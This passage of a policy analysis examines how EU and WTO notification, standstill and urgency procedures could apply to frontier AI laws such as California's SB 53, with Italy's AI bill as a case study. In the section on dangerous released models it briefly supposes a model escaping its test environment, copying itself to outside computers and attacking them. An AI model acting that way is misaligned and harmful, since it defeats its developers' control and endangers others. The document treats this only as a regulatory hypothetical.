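The WTO presents raising these concerns as a way to settle friction without litigation, and the small number of disputes is consistent with that. But this is weak evidence, because many of the concerns might never have become disputes anyway. The Committee also rarely records whether a concern has been resolved. A member may stop raising one because it got what it wanted or because it gave up, and a dormant concern can return when a new problem arises. When the Council for Trade in Goods asked its members to report on the concerns raised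 there, their answers indicated that they had at least partly resolved close to half. The TBT Committee had no such exercise when Lachmann wrote.

Members have raised concerns more often since the WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning at the end of the 2010s. They may be turning to the Committee because litigation has become less reliable, though the timing alone is not enough to establish this.

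### How many notifications, and how many go missing

WTO members submitted 5,206 notifications in 2025 and raised 40 new specific trade concerns, by the organisation's own count. In 2016, 79 members submitted 2,336 notifications, according to the WTO's *Twenty-Second Annual Review of the Implementation and Operation of the TBT Agreement* (2017). By late 2025, the cumulative totals had reached over 61,000 notifications and 886 concerns. Lachmann puts the totals in mid-2012 at about 15,000 notifications and 350 concerns, so total notifications have roughly quadrupled since then, while total concerns have grown about two and a half times.

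That is roughly one concern for every 70 notifications, whereas the EU procedure recently produced about one detailed opinion for every ten drafts. The comparison is loose, since some concerns are about rules that nobody notified and many objections go no further than emails between enquiry points. The workload may explain part of the gap. An official trying to read everything would face about 100 WTO notifications a week, compared with 15 in the EU procedure, and would have to find translations of many of the drafts. The Secretariat's guide therefore advises governments to concentrate on the goods and markets that matter to them.

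Evidence on whether members follow the recommendations is thin and mostly old. Freight News, a South African transport publication, reported figures from about 2020 that put the average comment period for most notifications at 56 days. That is close to the recommended 60, so very short periods can't be the norm. But the average can't be used to tell how often members allow the full 60 days. If half of the drafts had 90 days and the other half had 22, the average would also be 56, and a ministry that needed a translation would struggle with every 22-day draft.

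Missing notifications are harder to count, because the system has no record of a draft that a government never sent. Indirect evidence comes from the specific trade concerns that governments raise in the Committee about other members' measures. In 2015 only 49% of these concerns related to measures that had been notified, against a long-run average of 68%, according to the *Twenty-First Annual Review of the Implementation and Operation of the WTO Agreement*, a summary by tralac, a South African trade law centre. On the long-run figure, nearly a third of concerns were about measures that had not been notified.

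This does not mean that members fail to notify a third of their rules. Some of the measures may have fallen outside the duty to notify, for instance because the government expected little effect on trade. Governments also seldom complain about a missing notification unless they dislike the rule itself, as Lachmann points out, so harmless unnotified rules rarely appear in the figures. Late notifications are also hard to measure, because the number of complaints about too little time to comment depends on how much members care about the rule as well as on how late the notification arrived.

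Drafts that governments failed to notify would be easier to spot among frontier AI laws, because journalists, law firms and advocacy groups already follow the main bills from committee to signature. They pay less attention to agency orders and informal arrangements with developers.

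## Deciding which AI rules must be notified

The EU and WTO procedures were designed mainly for manufactured goods. Frontier AI laws mostly regulate companies. They set out what a developer must publish, whom it must tell when something goes wrong, and whom it must let in to check. Several of these duties are either borderline cases under the two procedures or outside their scope. A cooperative government can notify such a draft anyway, and some have. The wording of the scope matters most when a government doesn't want to share its draft, because it then needs only a plausible argument that the draft is out of scope.

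### What the EU procedure covers

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015), a member state must notify a draft that contains any of the following:

- *Technical specifications* set the characteristics a product must have, such as its quality, performance, safety or dimensions. Rules on labelling, test methods and procedures for checking compliance belong here too, as do rules on production methods that affect the finished product.
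- *Other requirements* protect consumers or the environment by controlling what happens to a product after it goes on sale, for instance how people may use it or must dispose of it. They count only if they can significantly influence the product's composition, nature or marketing.
- *Rules on services* are general requirements for starting or running an online service. They can apply to the provider, the service or the customer.
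- *Prohibitions* ban a product or an online service, or stop companies from setting up as providers.

Compliance must be compulsory, in law or in practice, in the member state or a major part of it.

An AI model that a company hosts in the cloud fits the definition of an online service well, because the customer normally pays, sends a request over the internet and gets an answer. But a rule on services is notifiable only if it is "specifically aimed" at online services. To decide this, officials have to look at the draft's stated reasons and its operative text. The government must notify the draft if at least some provisions are meant to regulate online services "in an explicit and targeted manner", but not if it affects them only implicitly or incidentally. For example, a law requiring providers of hosted AI models to report incidents would have to be notified. A general law on unfair dismissal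 would not, even though it applies to AI companies along with other employers.

This test doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only within the company, because no customer requests it as a service. The gap matters for frontier AI because developers may use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. California's duty to send the state regular assessments of the risks from internal use would therefore be hard to fit into the EU definitions.

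The Court of Justice has been deciding which national rules count as product rules since the 1990s. The European Commission's *Case-law on Directive (EU) 2015/1535* collects these rulings, and some of the reasoning applies to AI. The Court held that an Italian limit on asbestos fibres in workplace air was not a technical specification, because it did not define a characteristic of any product. But it classed Italy's quality standards for the water in which shellfish grow as a technical regulation, because producers could sell only shellfish grown in water that met them. A rule on guarding model weights inside a developer's data centre looks like the asbestos limit. If the law also banned the sale of any model trained without those safeguards, it would look more like the shellfish standards.

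Whether a rule must be notified can also depend on the penalty for breaking it. The Netherlands required farmers to vaccinate their pigs against a disease but did not restrict the sale or use of unvaccinated pigs, so the Court found that the rule was not a technical regulation. California's SB 53 fines developers that break its rules but does not take their models off the market. A government with a similar law could cite the Dutch ruling as a reason not to notify it. That argument is weaker for a rule on services, which counts as a technical regulation if it is compulsory for anyone providing the service. An AI agreement could remove the doubt by requiring governments to notify duties regardless of the penalty for breaking them.

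The 1996 ruling in *CIA Security* bears on two designs common in AI bills. The Court held that a law is not a technical regulation if it only empowers officials to write binding rules later and has no legal effect on anyone by itself. By this reasoning, a statute that created an AI regulator and left it to set every duty would not have to be notified. Other governments would see the regulator's draft rules only after the legislature had settled what the regulator could do. The Court also held that a duty to obtain prior approval for equipment is a technical regulation, even if officials have not yet written the administrative rules. A licensing scheme such as the one in the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before a model's release, would probably count for the same reason.

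### Whether AI is a good or a service

The WTO procedure has a bigger gap, because the TBT Agreement covers only goods. A warehouse robot with a model inside it is plainly a good, but a model that runs in an American data centre and answers questions from Nairobi is much harder to describe as one, since nothing passes through customs. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a WTO Secretariat report, describes the development and implementation of AI as, at its core, a computer service. That places much of the industry under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

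GATS has no equivalent of the TBT procedure for drafts. Article III requires members to publish their measures, normally by the time they take effect. Members must also inform the Council for Trade in Services, at least once a year, of new or changed laws that significantly affect trade in services covered by their commitments. By then it is too late to comment on a draft. Many schedules of commitments also leave out some or all computer services. By the WTO's count, 84 of 141 schedules include any commitments on computer services, and only 53 cover the whole sector.

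Newer WTO rules on the domestic regulation of services go further. They came into force in February 2024, and 72 governments accounting for 92.5% of world services trade have committed to them. These governments are expected to publish draft laws on licensing, qualifications and technical standards, give interested people a reasonable opportunity to comment, and consider the comments. A licensing scheme for hosted models could come under these rules. Publishing a draft is weaker than notifying it, though, because officials abroad have to find the text themselves.

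The WTO's e-commerce negotiations add little guidance on which AI rules must be notified. The negotiators settled a text in July 2024, but it was released without the support of the United States, Brazil and several other participants. It covers matters such as electronic signatures, contracts and spam, but omits source code and cross-border data flows, on which the negotiators could not agree.

Even if a model counts as a good, a rule about it may not be a technical regulation. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) explains that WTO judges ask whether the measure applies to an identifiable product, lays down characteristics of that product, and is mandatory. The second condition is the hardest for frontier AI laws to meet. A duty to publish a safety framework gives customers information about the company, but it does not require the model to have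 any particular property. Rules on how a company trains a model might qualify as rules on production methods, but only if they are closely enough connected to the characteristics of the finished product. The WTO's Appellate Body declined to draw this line in a dispute over seal products, saying that doing so raised important systemic issues.

The treaty's drafters also assumed that a product stays roughly the same after it is sold. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, 고 (Ko, 2026), a South Korean trade official, argues that AI does not fit rules built around tangible, static goods, because it has features of both goods and services and keeps changing. Classifying AI as one or the other may not settle much, because *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the AI Act's bans on certain AI systems could conflict with both GATS, which covers services,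 and the TBT Agreement, which covers goods.

### What governments have notified

In practice, governments have been less strict than lawyers about which AI rules to notify. The EU notified its proposal for the AI Act to the WTO in November 2021, as G/TBT/N/EU/850. In March 2022, China raised a specific trade concern, objecting that the definition of an AI system was too broad and that officials would be able to demand source code. The EU answered both objections on their merits. In June 2023 the TBT Committee held a session on "intangible digital products", including AI, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*. Kenya notified a code of practice for AI applications in April 2024, the first AI-specific notification from a developing country.

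Da Fonseca Azevedo estimates that WTO members had notified around 500 measures on digital products by July 2024 and had raised 51 trade concerns about such measures. She searched the organization's notification database for terms such as "software" and "algorithm" and sorted the 3,676 results by hand, so the estimate of 500 is rough. It includes measures on drones, 5G equipment, connected household devices and medical software, so far fewer notifications must be about AI itself, and fewer still about frontier models.

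Notification forms show that governments give little weight to whether AI is a good or a service. Members have to enter a product code, and the EU chose the code for information technology, while Kenya chose the customs heading for electrical machinery. Da Fonseca Azevedo concludes that members do not seem to be assessing which category AI belongs to. They have little reason to, because nobody complains when a government notifies a rule it did not have to notify.

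These notifications are good evidence that governments will share AI drafts even when it is doubtful that the procedure requires it, but poor evidence that they would share contentious ones. The EU wanted other countries to follow its Act, so it lost nothing by circulating the text. That text also lacked most of the rules that now matter for frontier AI, because the European Parliament and Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during later negotiations.

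A government that consults its own public already has a text it could notify, so the extra work would be small. South Korea allowed 40 days for comments on the decree under its AI Basic Act in late 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. Vietnam allowed three weeks for comments on its draft AI law that autumn, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology opened consultation on Draft Law* (2025). Foreign officials could presumably read both drafts online, but only if they knew about them and could read Korean or Vietnamese.

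### Five typical duties

Suppose a country drafts a law for developers who offer frontier models as cloud services. The law requires them to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, test each model before release, protect whistleblowers and allow outside audits. The middle column below assumes that the country is an EU member state and, for the sake of the example, that the EU has no AI Act. The last column assumes that the country is a WTO member, that the draft would affect trade, and that it does not follow an international standard.

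| Duty | Would the EU procedure catch it? | Would the WTO procedure catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Probably, as a rule on services | Probably not; it regulates the company and sets no product characteristic |
| Report incidents | Probably, if the incident involves a model on offer; doubtful for a model still in development | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Test before release | Yes, as a rule on services | Only if the model counts as a good |
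| Protect whistleblowers | Not by itself; it regulates employment | No |
| Allow audits | Probably, as a rule on services | Only if the model counts as a good and the audit checks a product requirement |

The audit duty is the least obvious case of the five. The TBT Agreement covers technical regulations and the procedures for checking that products meet technical regulations or standards, and a WTO panel in a palm oil dispute treated auditing as one such procedure. Many frontier audits would check both whether a model refuses to help with a bioweapon, which is something like a product requirement, and whether the company followed its own published framework, which concerns management and is much further from what the treaty covers.

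The Court of Justice has held that an EU state must send the full text of a law even if only some of its provisions are technical regulations, though it may bring the remaining provisions into force without waiting. If an AI bill contained both technical regulations and whistleblower protection, which is not a technical regulation, other governments would therefore see the whistleblower clause but could not delay it. This seems sensible for AI laws, because their duties tend to come in one bill and make sense only together. For example, a duty to report incidents is less useful if employees who notice them are afraid to speak.

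If the developer put the same model into a household robot, the WTO procedure would then probably cover the testing duty, although the risk the test is meant to detect might be the same. The way a company delivers a model is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether other governments should see the rules for it, and an agreement on frontier AI should define its scope by the model instead.

### State laws, soft law, security and bills

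Under Article 3.2 of the TBT Agreement, the US federal government must also notify state rules, unless they match a national rule it has already notified. This exception would not apply to California's or New York's law, because there is no federal frontier AI statute for them to match. New York copied California's text, but the exception does not cover a match with another state's law.

The EU directive refers to a list of authorities whose rules it covers. A frontier AI agreement could similarly list California and New York. That would be simple, but it would leave out the next state to legislate. Covering every government directly below the national one, as the TBT Agreement does, is safer, though it would require the federal government to follow 50 state legislatures.

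The duty to notify should cover codes, standards and guidance, because much of the detail of frontier regulation is in nominally voluntary documents. The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents, for example, come from a code of practice, not the AI Act. China's national standard on the safety of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally only recommended. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how enforceable the standard's more stringent measures are.

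The EU directive handles voluntary measures well. It treats a code of practice as effectively compulsory if a law refers to it and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with that law. It also covers voluntary agreements that a public authority has signed, if they commit companies, in the general interest, to technical specifications or rules on services. This would include a written agreement between a government and several AI developers on testing before release. The TBT Agreement puts voluntary standards under a separate code of good practice, but governments sometimes use the ordinary notification form for voluntary measures too. The United States did so in 2023 for a cybersecurity label for connected devices.

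A workable test is to require notification of guidance only if following it gives a company legal protection or ignoring it creates a legal risk. Requiring a regulator to notify every answer to a frequently asked question would discourage it from answering.

A government could describe almost any frontier AI rule as a national security measure, since the harms such rules address include cyberattacks and weapons. That description alone would not exempt the rule from either procedure. The TBT Agreement lists national security among the legitimate objectives of a technical regulation, which implies that it covers regulations with that aim. For the EU procedure, the Court of Justice has held that a government's reasons for a measure do not affect whether it is a technical regulation.

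Both systems still make an exception for security. Article 10.8 of the TBT Agreement lets a member withhold information if the member itself judges that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. No major power will join a new agreement without a similar exception, but it can be narrow. A state that tests whether AI models can help to make a pathogen has good reason to keep the exact questions secret. It could still notify the requirement to take the test and which developers it covers, because the companies will have to know this anyway.

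The EU directive's definition of a draft doesn't depend on who wrote it. Read literally, it includes even a bill that a single opposition member introduces with no chance of passing. A notification procedure for frontier AI would have to cover legislators' bills, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the three federal proposals all came from legislators. But requiring notification of every bill on the day it is introduced would make the serious ones hard to find.

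Committee approval is a reasonable point at which to require notification of a bill. Most bills with no chance of passing never get that far, and both chambers can usually still amend a bill after a committee approves it. This threshold works less well in parliamentary systems, where a government with a majority may have settled the text before any committee sees it. For government bills, the duty to notify should therefore apply to the ministry's draft.

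### A model definition

A definition along these lines would reflect the choices above:

> A notifiable frontier AI rule is a draft measure that explicitly creates, changes or removes a duty for developers of general-purpose AI models, where the duty depends on a model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it or the scale of harm it could cause. This includes changes to the definitions and thresholds that decide who has the duty. The measure may be a government bill, another bill that a legislative committee has approved, an agency rule, or a code, standard or agreement that gives companies legal protection if they follow it. It may come from a national government or a government at the level directly below. A state may withhold details whose publication would endanger its security, but must still notify the measure's existence, scope and main effects.

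The word "explicitly" excludes general laws, as the EU's test for rules on services does. The definition does not mention goods, services, payment or effects on trade, so it applies equally to a model in a robot, a model in the cloud and a model that the developer uses only internally. It would cover all five duties in the example, including whistleblower protection if the law gave it specifically to employees of frontier developers. It would also cover a statute that only set up a regulator, if the statute specified which developers the regulator could bind. A drafter could make this certain by naming enabling laws in the definition.

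It would produce some needless notifications. A regulator that added one question to its incident form would arguably be changing a duty. So would an agency that raised a compute threshold to keep up with better hardware, though other governments would probably want to know about that change. Officials abroad would also spend a week reading some bills that cleared committee but then failed on the floor.

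These errors do little harm if notification does not always trigger a standstill. The EU directive already separates the two. When a government ties a technical specification to a tax break or other financial measure, it must notify the draft but does not have to wait before adopting it. An AI agreement could do the same for codes, forms and adjustments to thresholds, and keep the standstill for measures that impose substantial new duties. Governments would then have less reason to dispute the definition, since they could notify a minor draft by email without delaying it for three months.

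The rules that the definition misses are more worrying. China's Interim Measures apply to generative AI services of any size, and impose duties regardless of capability, compute or the scale of harm. China could amend them without notifying anyone, while reading every draft from California and Brussels. Other members might reasonably refuse an agreement on those terms. Extending the definition to all rules on generative AI would fix this, but it would also bring in laws on deepfakes, copyright and online content, where governments disagree more deeply and produce more drafts. A compromise would include any rule that applies to general-purpose models above an agreed size, even if it also applies to smaller ones. This would cover much of China's regime, but also a good deal of content regulation unrelated to catastrophic risk.

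General laws would still escape notification. A cybersecurity statute or a change in product liability could affect a frontier developer more than a dedicated AI law would, without mentioning models. Rules on specialised systems, such as models that design proteins, would also escape notification, although these systems may be dangerous without being general-purpose.

Informal pressure is the hardest case. The White House task force's deadline for hiring outside auditors may influence developers more than many statutes do, but if it exists only as a request, there may be no draft measure to notify. South Korea's promise not to impose fines for at least a year also changed the practical effect of its law without altering any duty. An agreement could let any member ask another whether it is planning or applying such a policy, and require a written answer. The TBT Agreement's enquiry points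 already answer questions about technical rules, so governments have offices used to this kind of work.

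## Deciding when to notify and how long to pause

A government can share a draft too early or too late. In the first weeks of drafting, a ministry may know only that it wants developers to test their models before release. Officials abroad can't say much about that without knowing which models the rule would cover or what would count as a test. By the week of the final vote, they can read every clause, but the people who negotiated the text for months are reluctant to reopen it.

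Under the European Commission's guide to the EU procedure, each member state chooses a stage for notification that suits its own legislative process, as long as substantial amendments are still possible. This flexibility accommodates 27 different constitutions, but a government that wants to avoid objections could exploit it. Because a parliament can in principle rewrite a bill until it votes, a government with a safe majority could notify a text it has no intention of changing and argue that it had met the condition.

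The WTO procedure names no fixed moment either. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* asks only for notification at an "early appropriate stage".

### Cabinet approval, introduction or the final vote

An agreement on frontier AI laws could require governments to notify drafts when the cabinet approves them. Foreign comments would then reach the civil servants who wrote the text, and they could change a definition without a public defeat for anyone. But the legislature might later rewrite the draft, and bills that come from legislators, as SB 53 did, never go before a cabinet.

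A bill's introduction in parliament is easier to identify, since nearly every legislature records the date and publishes the text. It is also early enough for comments to matter. But notifying at this stage would produce many notices about bills that never become law, because most bills introduced in American legislatures fail.

Just before the final vote, the text is nearly complete and the bill is likely to pass. A standstill at that point disrupts the legislature's timetable the most and gives commenters the least influence. Other governments would have three months to translate the law and prepare for it, but they could no longer affect it.

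Notifying at committee approval, or at the ministry's draft stage for a government bill, avoids the worst of these problems. Governments could also borrow the WTO's early notice and send a one-page outline when serious work begins, without triggering a pause. A ministry abroad planning its own incident-reporting rule could then get in touch before either country settled on a deadline.

### When the text changes late

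Late amendments can defeat any of these choices. The EU added the chapter on general-purpose models to its AI Act only after it had notified the Act to the WTO. In California, legislators can replace almost the whole text of a bill near the end of the session, as long as the final version is public for 72 hours before the vote. They were still amending SB 53 on 5 September 2025 and passed it on 13 September, and the governor signed it on 29 September.

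If California had been subject to the EU's duty to notify again, and the September amendments had been significant enough to trigger it, the state could not have adopted SB 53 before 5 December. By then, the governor's October deadline for signing it would have passed.

A duty to notify again whenever an amendment adds a requirement discourages good amendments along with bad ones. Suppose a legislator discovers in August that a bill's definition of an incident leaves out stolen model weights. Fixing the definition would add a requirement and restart the standstill period, so the sponsor might leave the gap and promise to deal with it next year. Without the duty, though, a state could notify a harmless bill with little in it and add the substance later.

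A second pause of 30 days, limited to comments on the changed clauses, would be a reasonable compromise. It should cover amendments that remove safety duties, which the EU rule mostly does not, as well as those that add them. A 30-day pause on SB 53 starting on 5 September would have ended on 5 October, just inside the governor's signing period. The legislature would have left by then, so commenters could have hoped only for a veto or a promise to amend the law later. New York's governor obtained such a promise when she signed the RAISE Act.

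### A calendar for one law

Suppose a country notifies a draft law on 1 March 2027 that would require developers to test frontier models before offering them to customers. The table applies the time limits of both procedures to this draft. The last column adds the six months that WTO members normally leave between publishing a rule and bringing it into force, assuming the country publishes the law on the day it adopts it.

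| What happens after notification | Earliest adoption, about | Entry into force, about |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day comment period, as the WTO recommends | 30 April 2027 | 30 October 2027 |
| Three-month standstill, no formal objection | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| Detailed opinion on a service rule | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Detailed opinion on a product rule | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
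| 12-month block while the EU prepares a common rule | 1 March 2028 | 1 September 2028 |
| The same block extended to 18 months | 1 September 2028 | 1 March 2029 |

The exact dates are a day or so later. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2026) lists 17 July as the end of the three-month standstill for a German draft received on 16 April 2026. Counted the same way, the standstill for the invented draft would end on 2 June.

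The European Commission reported that it imposed a 12-month wait on only five of the 3,553 drafts that member states notified from 2016 to 2020, three about organic farming and two about disposable plastics. Its power to impose this wait is narrower for online services, where it must already have sent a proposal on the subject to the Parliament and Council, whereas for products it only has to announce that it intends to act. The national draft must also conflict with the proposal, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2022).

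An objection delays a testing rule two months longer if the rule covers a product than if it covers a service. This distinction makes little sense for frontier AI, since the same model may run in a robot and as a cloud service. An AI agreement should set the same pause for both, and four months in total is probably enough for a few dozen drafts a year.

California's calendar shows how these periods would fit a real legislature. In odd-numbered years, legislators introduce most bills by late February and finish voting in the second week of September. The governor then has until about mid-October to sign or veto the bills that passed. If a committee approved the testing bill in mid-April 2027 and the state notified it at once, the standstill would end in mid-July, or in mid-August if an objection triggered the four-month limit. The legislature would often not have held its final vote by then,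 so the pause might not delay the bill.

Under the six-month limit for products, an objection would hold the bill until mid-October, when the legislature is in recess and the signing period is ending. A bill notified in mid-July would face the same problem even without an objection. Legislators could return to it in January 2028, but most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the year after enactment. A three-month pause would therefore delay the testing duty by a year, from January 2028 to January 2029. The consequences are harsher in even-numbered years, because the two-year session ends on 31 August and unfinished bills lapse.

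The length of a standstill therefore matters less than when it starts. Members of an AI agreement could publish their legislative calendars each January, including the last date a state could notify a bill and still pass it that year. They could also let a legislature hold its final vote during the standstill if the law delayed its own legal effect until the standstill ended and allowed the government to withdraw it. Lawyers would have to check whether each member's constitution permits this.

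### What the delay costs

Frontier developers release models faster than most legislatures pass laws. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 97 days later on 12 November, and GPT-5.2 29 days after that on 11 December. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 73 days later on 5 February 2026. A standstill from 1 March to 1 June lasts 92 days, longer than two of those three intervals. A developer releasing a model every 73 days would release three or four between the invented law's notification and its entry into force on 1 December.

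How much a delay matters depends on the duty. A three-month delay to an incident-reporting rule means regulators miss that period's reports, but the rule then covers every model still in use. A rule that requires testing before release could miss every model released during the wait. The wait could also encourage developers to release models earlier, because they can estimate from the notification when the duty will begin. The drafter can remove most of that incentive by also requiring tests of any model that a company still offers when the law takes effect.

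A pause also takes up a larger share of a law's life if the law is short-lived. Three months is 5% of the life of a law that lasts five years, but 12.5% for one that the legislature rewrites after two. Frontier AI laws look more like the second kind. California, for example, was planning to go beyond SB 53 before the law had been in force for a year.

On the other hand, the standstill and the preparation period can overlap, because companies can read the notified draft from the first day. If the country adopted the testing law unchanged on 1 June, it could count the three months since notification towards the six months of preparation and bring the law into force on 1 September. Developers would object that they can't build a compliance system around a draft, which is a reasonable objection to a complicated law. But the overlap seems fair for a rule that requires them to send an existing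 test report to a regulator.

A standstill would add the most delay to agency rules, since an agency can often finish a rule in weeks. But many agencies already hold public consultations. If a government opened its consultation and notified the draft on the same day, the added delay would be only the part of the standstill that remained after the consultation closed, about seven weeks for a 40-day consultation.

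### Urgent rules in the two procedures

Both procedures let a government skip the wait in an emergency. They differ over who decides that there is one.

Article 6(7) of the European Union directive lets a member state skip the standstill when "serious and unforeseeable circumstances" force it to prepare a rule too quickly to consult anyone. The circumstances must relate to the protection of public health or safety, animals or plants, or, for rules on online services, to public policy, especially the protection of minors. The state must still send the draft and explain the urgency, and the Commission decides whether to accept the claim. If the Commission accepts, neither the three-month standstill nor the longer waits apply. If it refuses, the ordinary standstill runs from the date of notification.

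The Commission usually decides on requests for urgent treatment within several working days. On 13 May 2026, Malta notified draft rules against the recreational use of nitrous oxide (laughing gas) and asked for urgent treatment. The Commission agreed on 18 May, but noted that this did not settle whether the draft complied with EU law (European Commission, *Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

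| Year | Drafts notified | Urgency requests | Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 700 | 51 | 41 |
| 2017 | 676 | 34 | 28 |
| 2018 | 666 | 35 | 21 |
| 2019 | 657 | 39 | 29 |
| 2020 | 854 | 187 | 164 |

From 2016 to 2020, the Commission accepted 283 of 346 requests for urgent treatment, or 82%. The pandemic raised both the number of requests and the share accepted. From 2016 to 2019, governments requested urgent treatment for about 6% of their drafts, and the Commission accepted three in four of those requests. In 2020, they requested it for more than a fifth of their drafts, and the Commission accepted 88% of the requests.

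Acceptance rates vary widely between countries. The Commission accepted 44 of Sweden's 46 requests, 40 of which concerned chemicals, and only three of Greece's 16. It has refused governments that cited purely economic reasons, their own administrative delays, a deadline for carrying out an EU directive, or the political timetable before an election. It would presumably also refuse a government that wanted to pass an AI law before an election.

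When a field keeps producing new hazards, the emergency route can become a normal way to legislate, which is a risk for any urgency exception for AI. In the chemicals sector, member states notified 167 drafts in the five years and requested urgent treatment for 83, about half. Many of these requests were probably for bans on new drugs, since the Commission lists psychotropic substances and narcotics first among the cases it accepted. Member states requested urgent treatment for only 12 of 255 drafts on online services, but few of those drafts dealt with dangers that had appeared suddenly.

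Article 2.10 of the TBT Agreement is broader, covering urgent dangers to health, safety, the environment or national security, including those that have not yet materialised. A member may skip the usual steps as it finds necessary. The member doesn't need anyone's permission, so there is no acceptance rate to compare with the EU's. Once it has adopted the rule, it must immediately notify the other members, explain the urgent problem, and accept and discuss comments. It also doesn't have to observe the usual interval before the rule enters into force.

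A government can misuse this freedom more easily, although other members can still complain in the TBT Committee. But some states would refuse to let an international body decide whether they faced a security emergency, and they may accept only the WTO version.

### When a released model turns out to be dangerous

Suppose testers find that a model already on sale gives a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. The government may not need a new law. If a regulator can already order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, as the Commission can under the AI Act, it can do so the same day. The EU directive covers rules on services only if they are "of a general nature", so an order to one company about one model would not need notification. An AI agreement should also exempt such orders. Governments would then have to notify emergency measures only when they lack the power to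 issue such an order or want a rule for every developer.

For such a rule, the danger to public safety would be serious enough under either procedure, but the EU version's requirement that it be "unforeseeable" is harder to meet. Researchers and governments have warned for years that models might help people make weapons, and several laws define catastrophic risk with that possibility in mind. A strict official could therefore say that the legislature had plenty of time to prepare. The better reading is that the general danger was foreseeable but this model's ability was not. The Commission might well accept that reading, since it has accepted urgent measures against terrorism, which is also foreseeable in general.

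A model that escapes its test environment is a harder case. If it has copied itself to outside computers or is attacking them, the safety ground clearly applies. If engineers stopped it within an hour and nobody was harmed, a government would be legislating to prevent another escape. The WTO wording covers problems that threaten to arise, but the EU wording applies less clearly. Repeated escapes would give a government a stronger reason to act, but they would also make it harder to meet the EU requirement that the circumstances be unforeseeable.

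The directive already has a lighter test for rules on online financial services. A state must show that the circumstances are serious and threaten the security and integrity of the financial system, but not that they were unforeseeable. An AI agreement could copy this approach by requiring a state to provide evidence of a serious danger from a specific capability or incident, not just general worry about AI, and to explain why the ordinary standstill would make the danger worse.

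### A shorter pause, later review or a rule that expires

A shorter pause for urgent rules, say 14 days, would give other governments time to spot an obvious mistake. It would be useful when a legislature needs a couple of weeks to pass the bill anyway. But 14 days is too long when a danger is spreading by the hour, and too short for a ministry that needs a complicated rule translated. The pause might then delay the rule without producing useful comments.

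If a state can adopt a rule first and hear comments afterwards, it can respond to an immediate danger without waiting. In 2020 EU governments notified about 150 COVID measures after adopting them, and the Commission says the system let governments learn what the others had done. The pandemic also showed why it matters to notify quickly. Early on, some member states restricted the movement of masks and other protective equipment. Others responded with their own restrictions, which spread to more products and eventually to medicines. Governments frightened by the same AI model could set off a similar sequence, in which one country bans a capability and its neighbours restrict access to the tests or safeguards they all need.

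Comments meet more resistance once a rule is in force than at the draft stage, because by then the ministry has defended the rule in public and companies have paid to comply. Setting an expiry date for an emergency rule reduces this problem, because the government must justify the rule again to keep it.

An emergency rule has to last long enough for its permanent replacement to go through the ordinary procedure. Suppose a country adopts an emergency rule on 1 March 2027 and lets it lapse after six months, on 1 September. To replace it without a gap under a three-month standstill, the ministry would have to notify a permanent draft by 1 June. If another government then objected and the standstill grew to four months, the replacement would be a month late. If the emergency rule instead lasted nine months, until 1 December, the ministry could notify the permanent draft as late as 1 August, five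 months after adopting the emergency rule, and still avoid a gap if another government objected.

For frontier AI, an emergency rule that lasts nine months and is notified on the day it is adopted seems best. The state would decide for itself whether to act, as in the WTO procedure, but would have to publish its reasons, leaving out details that could help someone misuse the model. It could renew the rule only with new evidence of danger. Otherwise, a government could keep renewing it indefinitely without ever waiting for comments.

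## Whether comments change the draft

A standstill is justified mainly if comments improve the draft while the state waits. Two AI laws can help test this, because the notified text and the objections to it can be compared with the adopted law. Italy notified a national AI bill under the EU procedure in 2024 and changed much of what the European Commission criticised. The EU notified its AI Act to the WTO in 2021, and China objected at several meetings in 2022 and 2023, with little visible effect.

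### Italy's AI bill

The Italian government approved its bill in April 2024 and notified it on 2 August, the day after the AI Act entered into force. Most of the bill set out principles for using AI in fields such as health care, work and the courts. Agrati (2025) writes in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* that only two articles contained technical rules.

Article 23 would have required broadcasters and streaming services to label any content that AI had created or altered, even in part, with the letters "IA" at the beginning and end of the transmission. Audio would have needed an announcement or another recognisable signal, and video-sharing platforms would have had to give users a way to declare that an upload was made with AI. Article 50 of the AI Act already covers much of this. It requires providers to make AI output detectable as artificial and those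 who use AI to produce certain content to disclose it, but it doesn't prescribe any letters or specify when they must appear.

Under Article 5, public authorities were to steer their purchasing platforms towards AI suppliers that kept and processed "critical data" in data centres in Italy. This would have put a supplier with an equally secure data centre in France at a disadvantage, which is the kind of barrier the EU procedure exists to catch.

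The Commission sent a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814, on 4 November. This was probably the last day of the three-month standstill, since 2 November was a Saturday. The Commission warned that it might start infringement proceedings if Italy adopted the text without dealing with the objections.

The opinion extended the standstill to early December if the contested clauses were rules on online services, or to early February 2025 if they were product rules. Committee records from the Senato della Repubblica (2024), the upper house, show that senators discussed amendments on 20 and 27 November and did not return to the bill until 11 March, after both dates had passed. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) attributes the slow progress partly to the opinion. The senators may also have been waiting for the budget committee's view on what the amendments would cost; the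 chair reported that view when they resumed.

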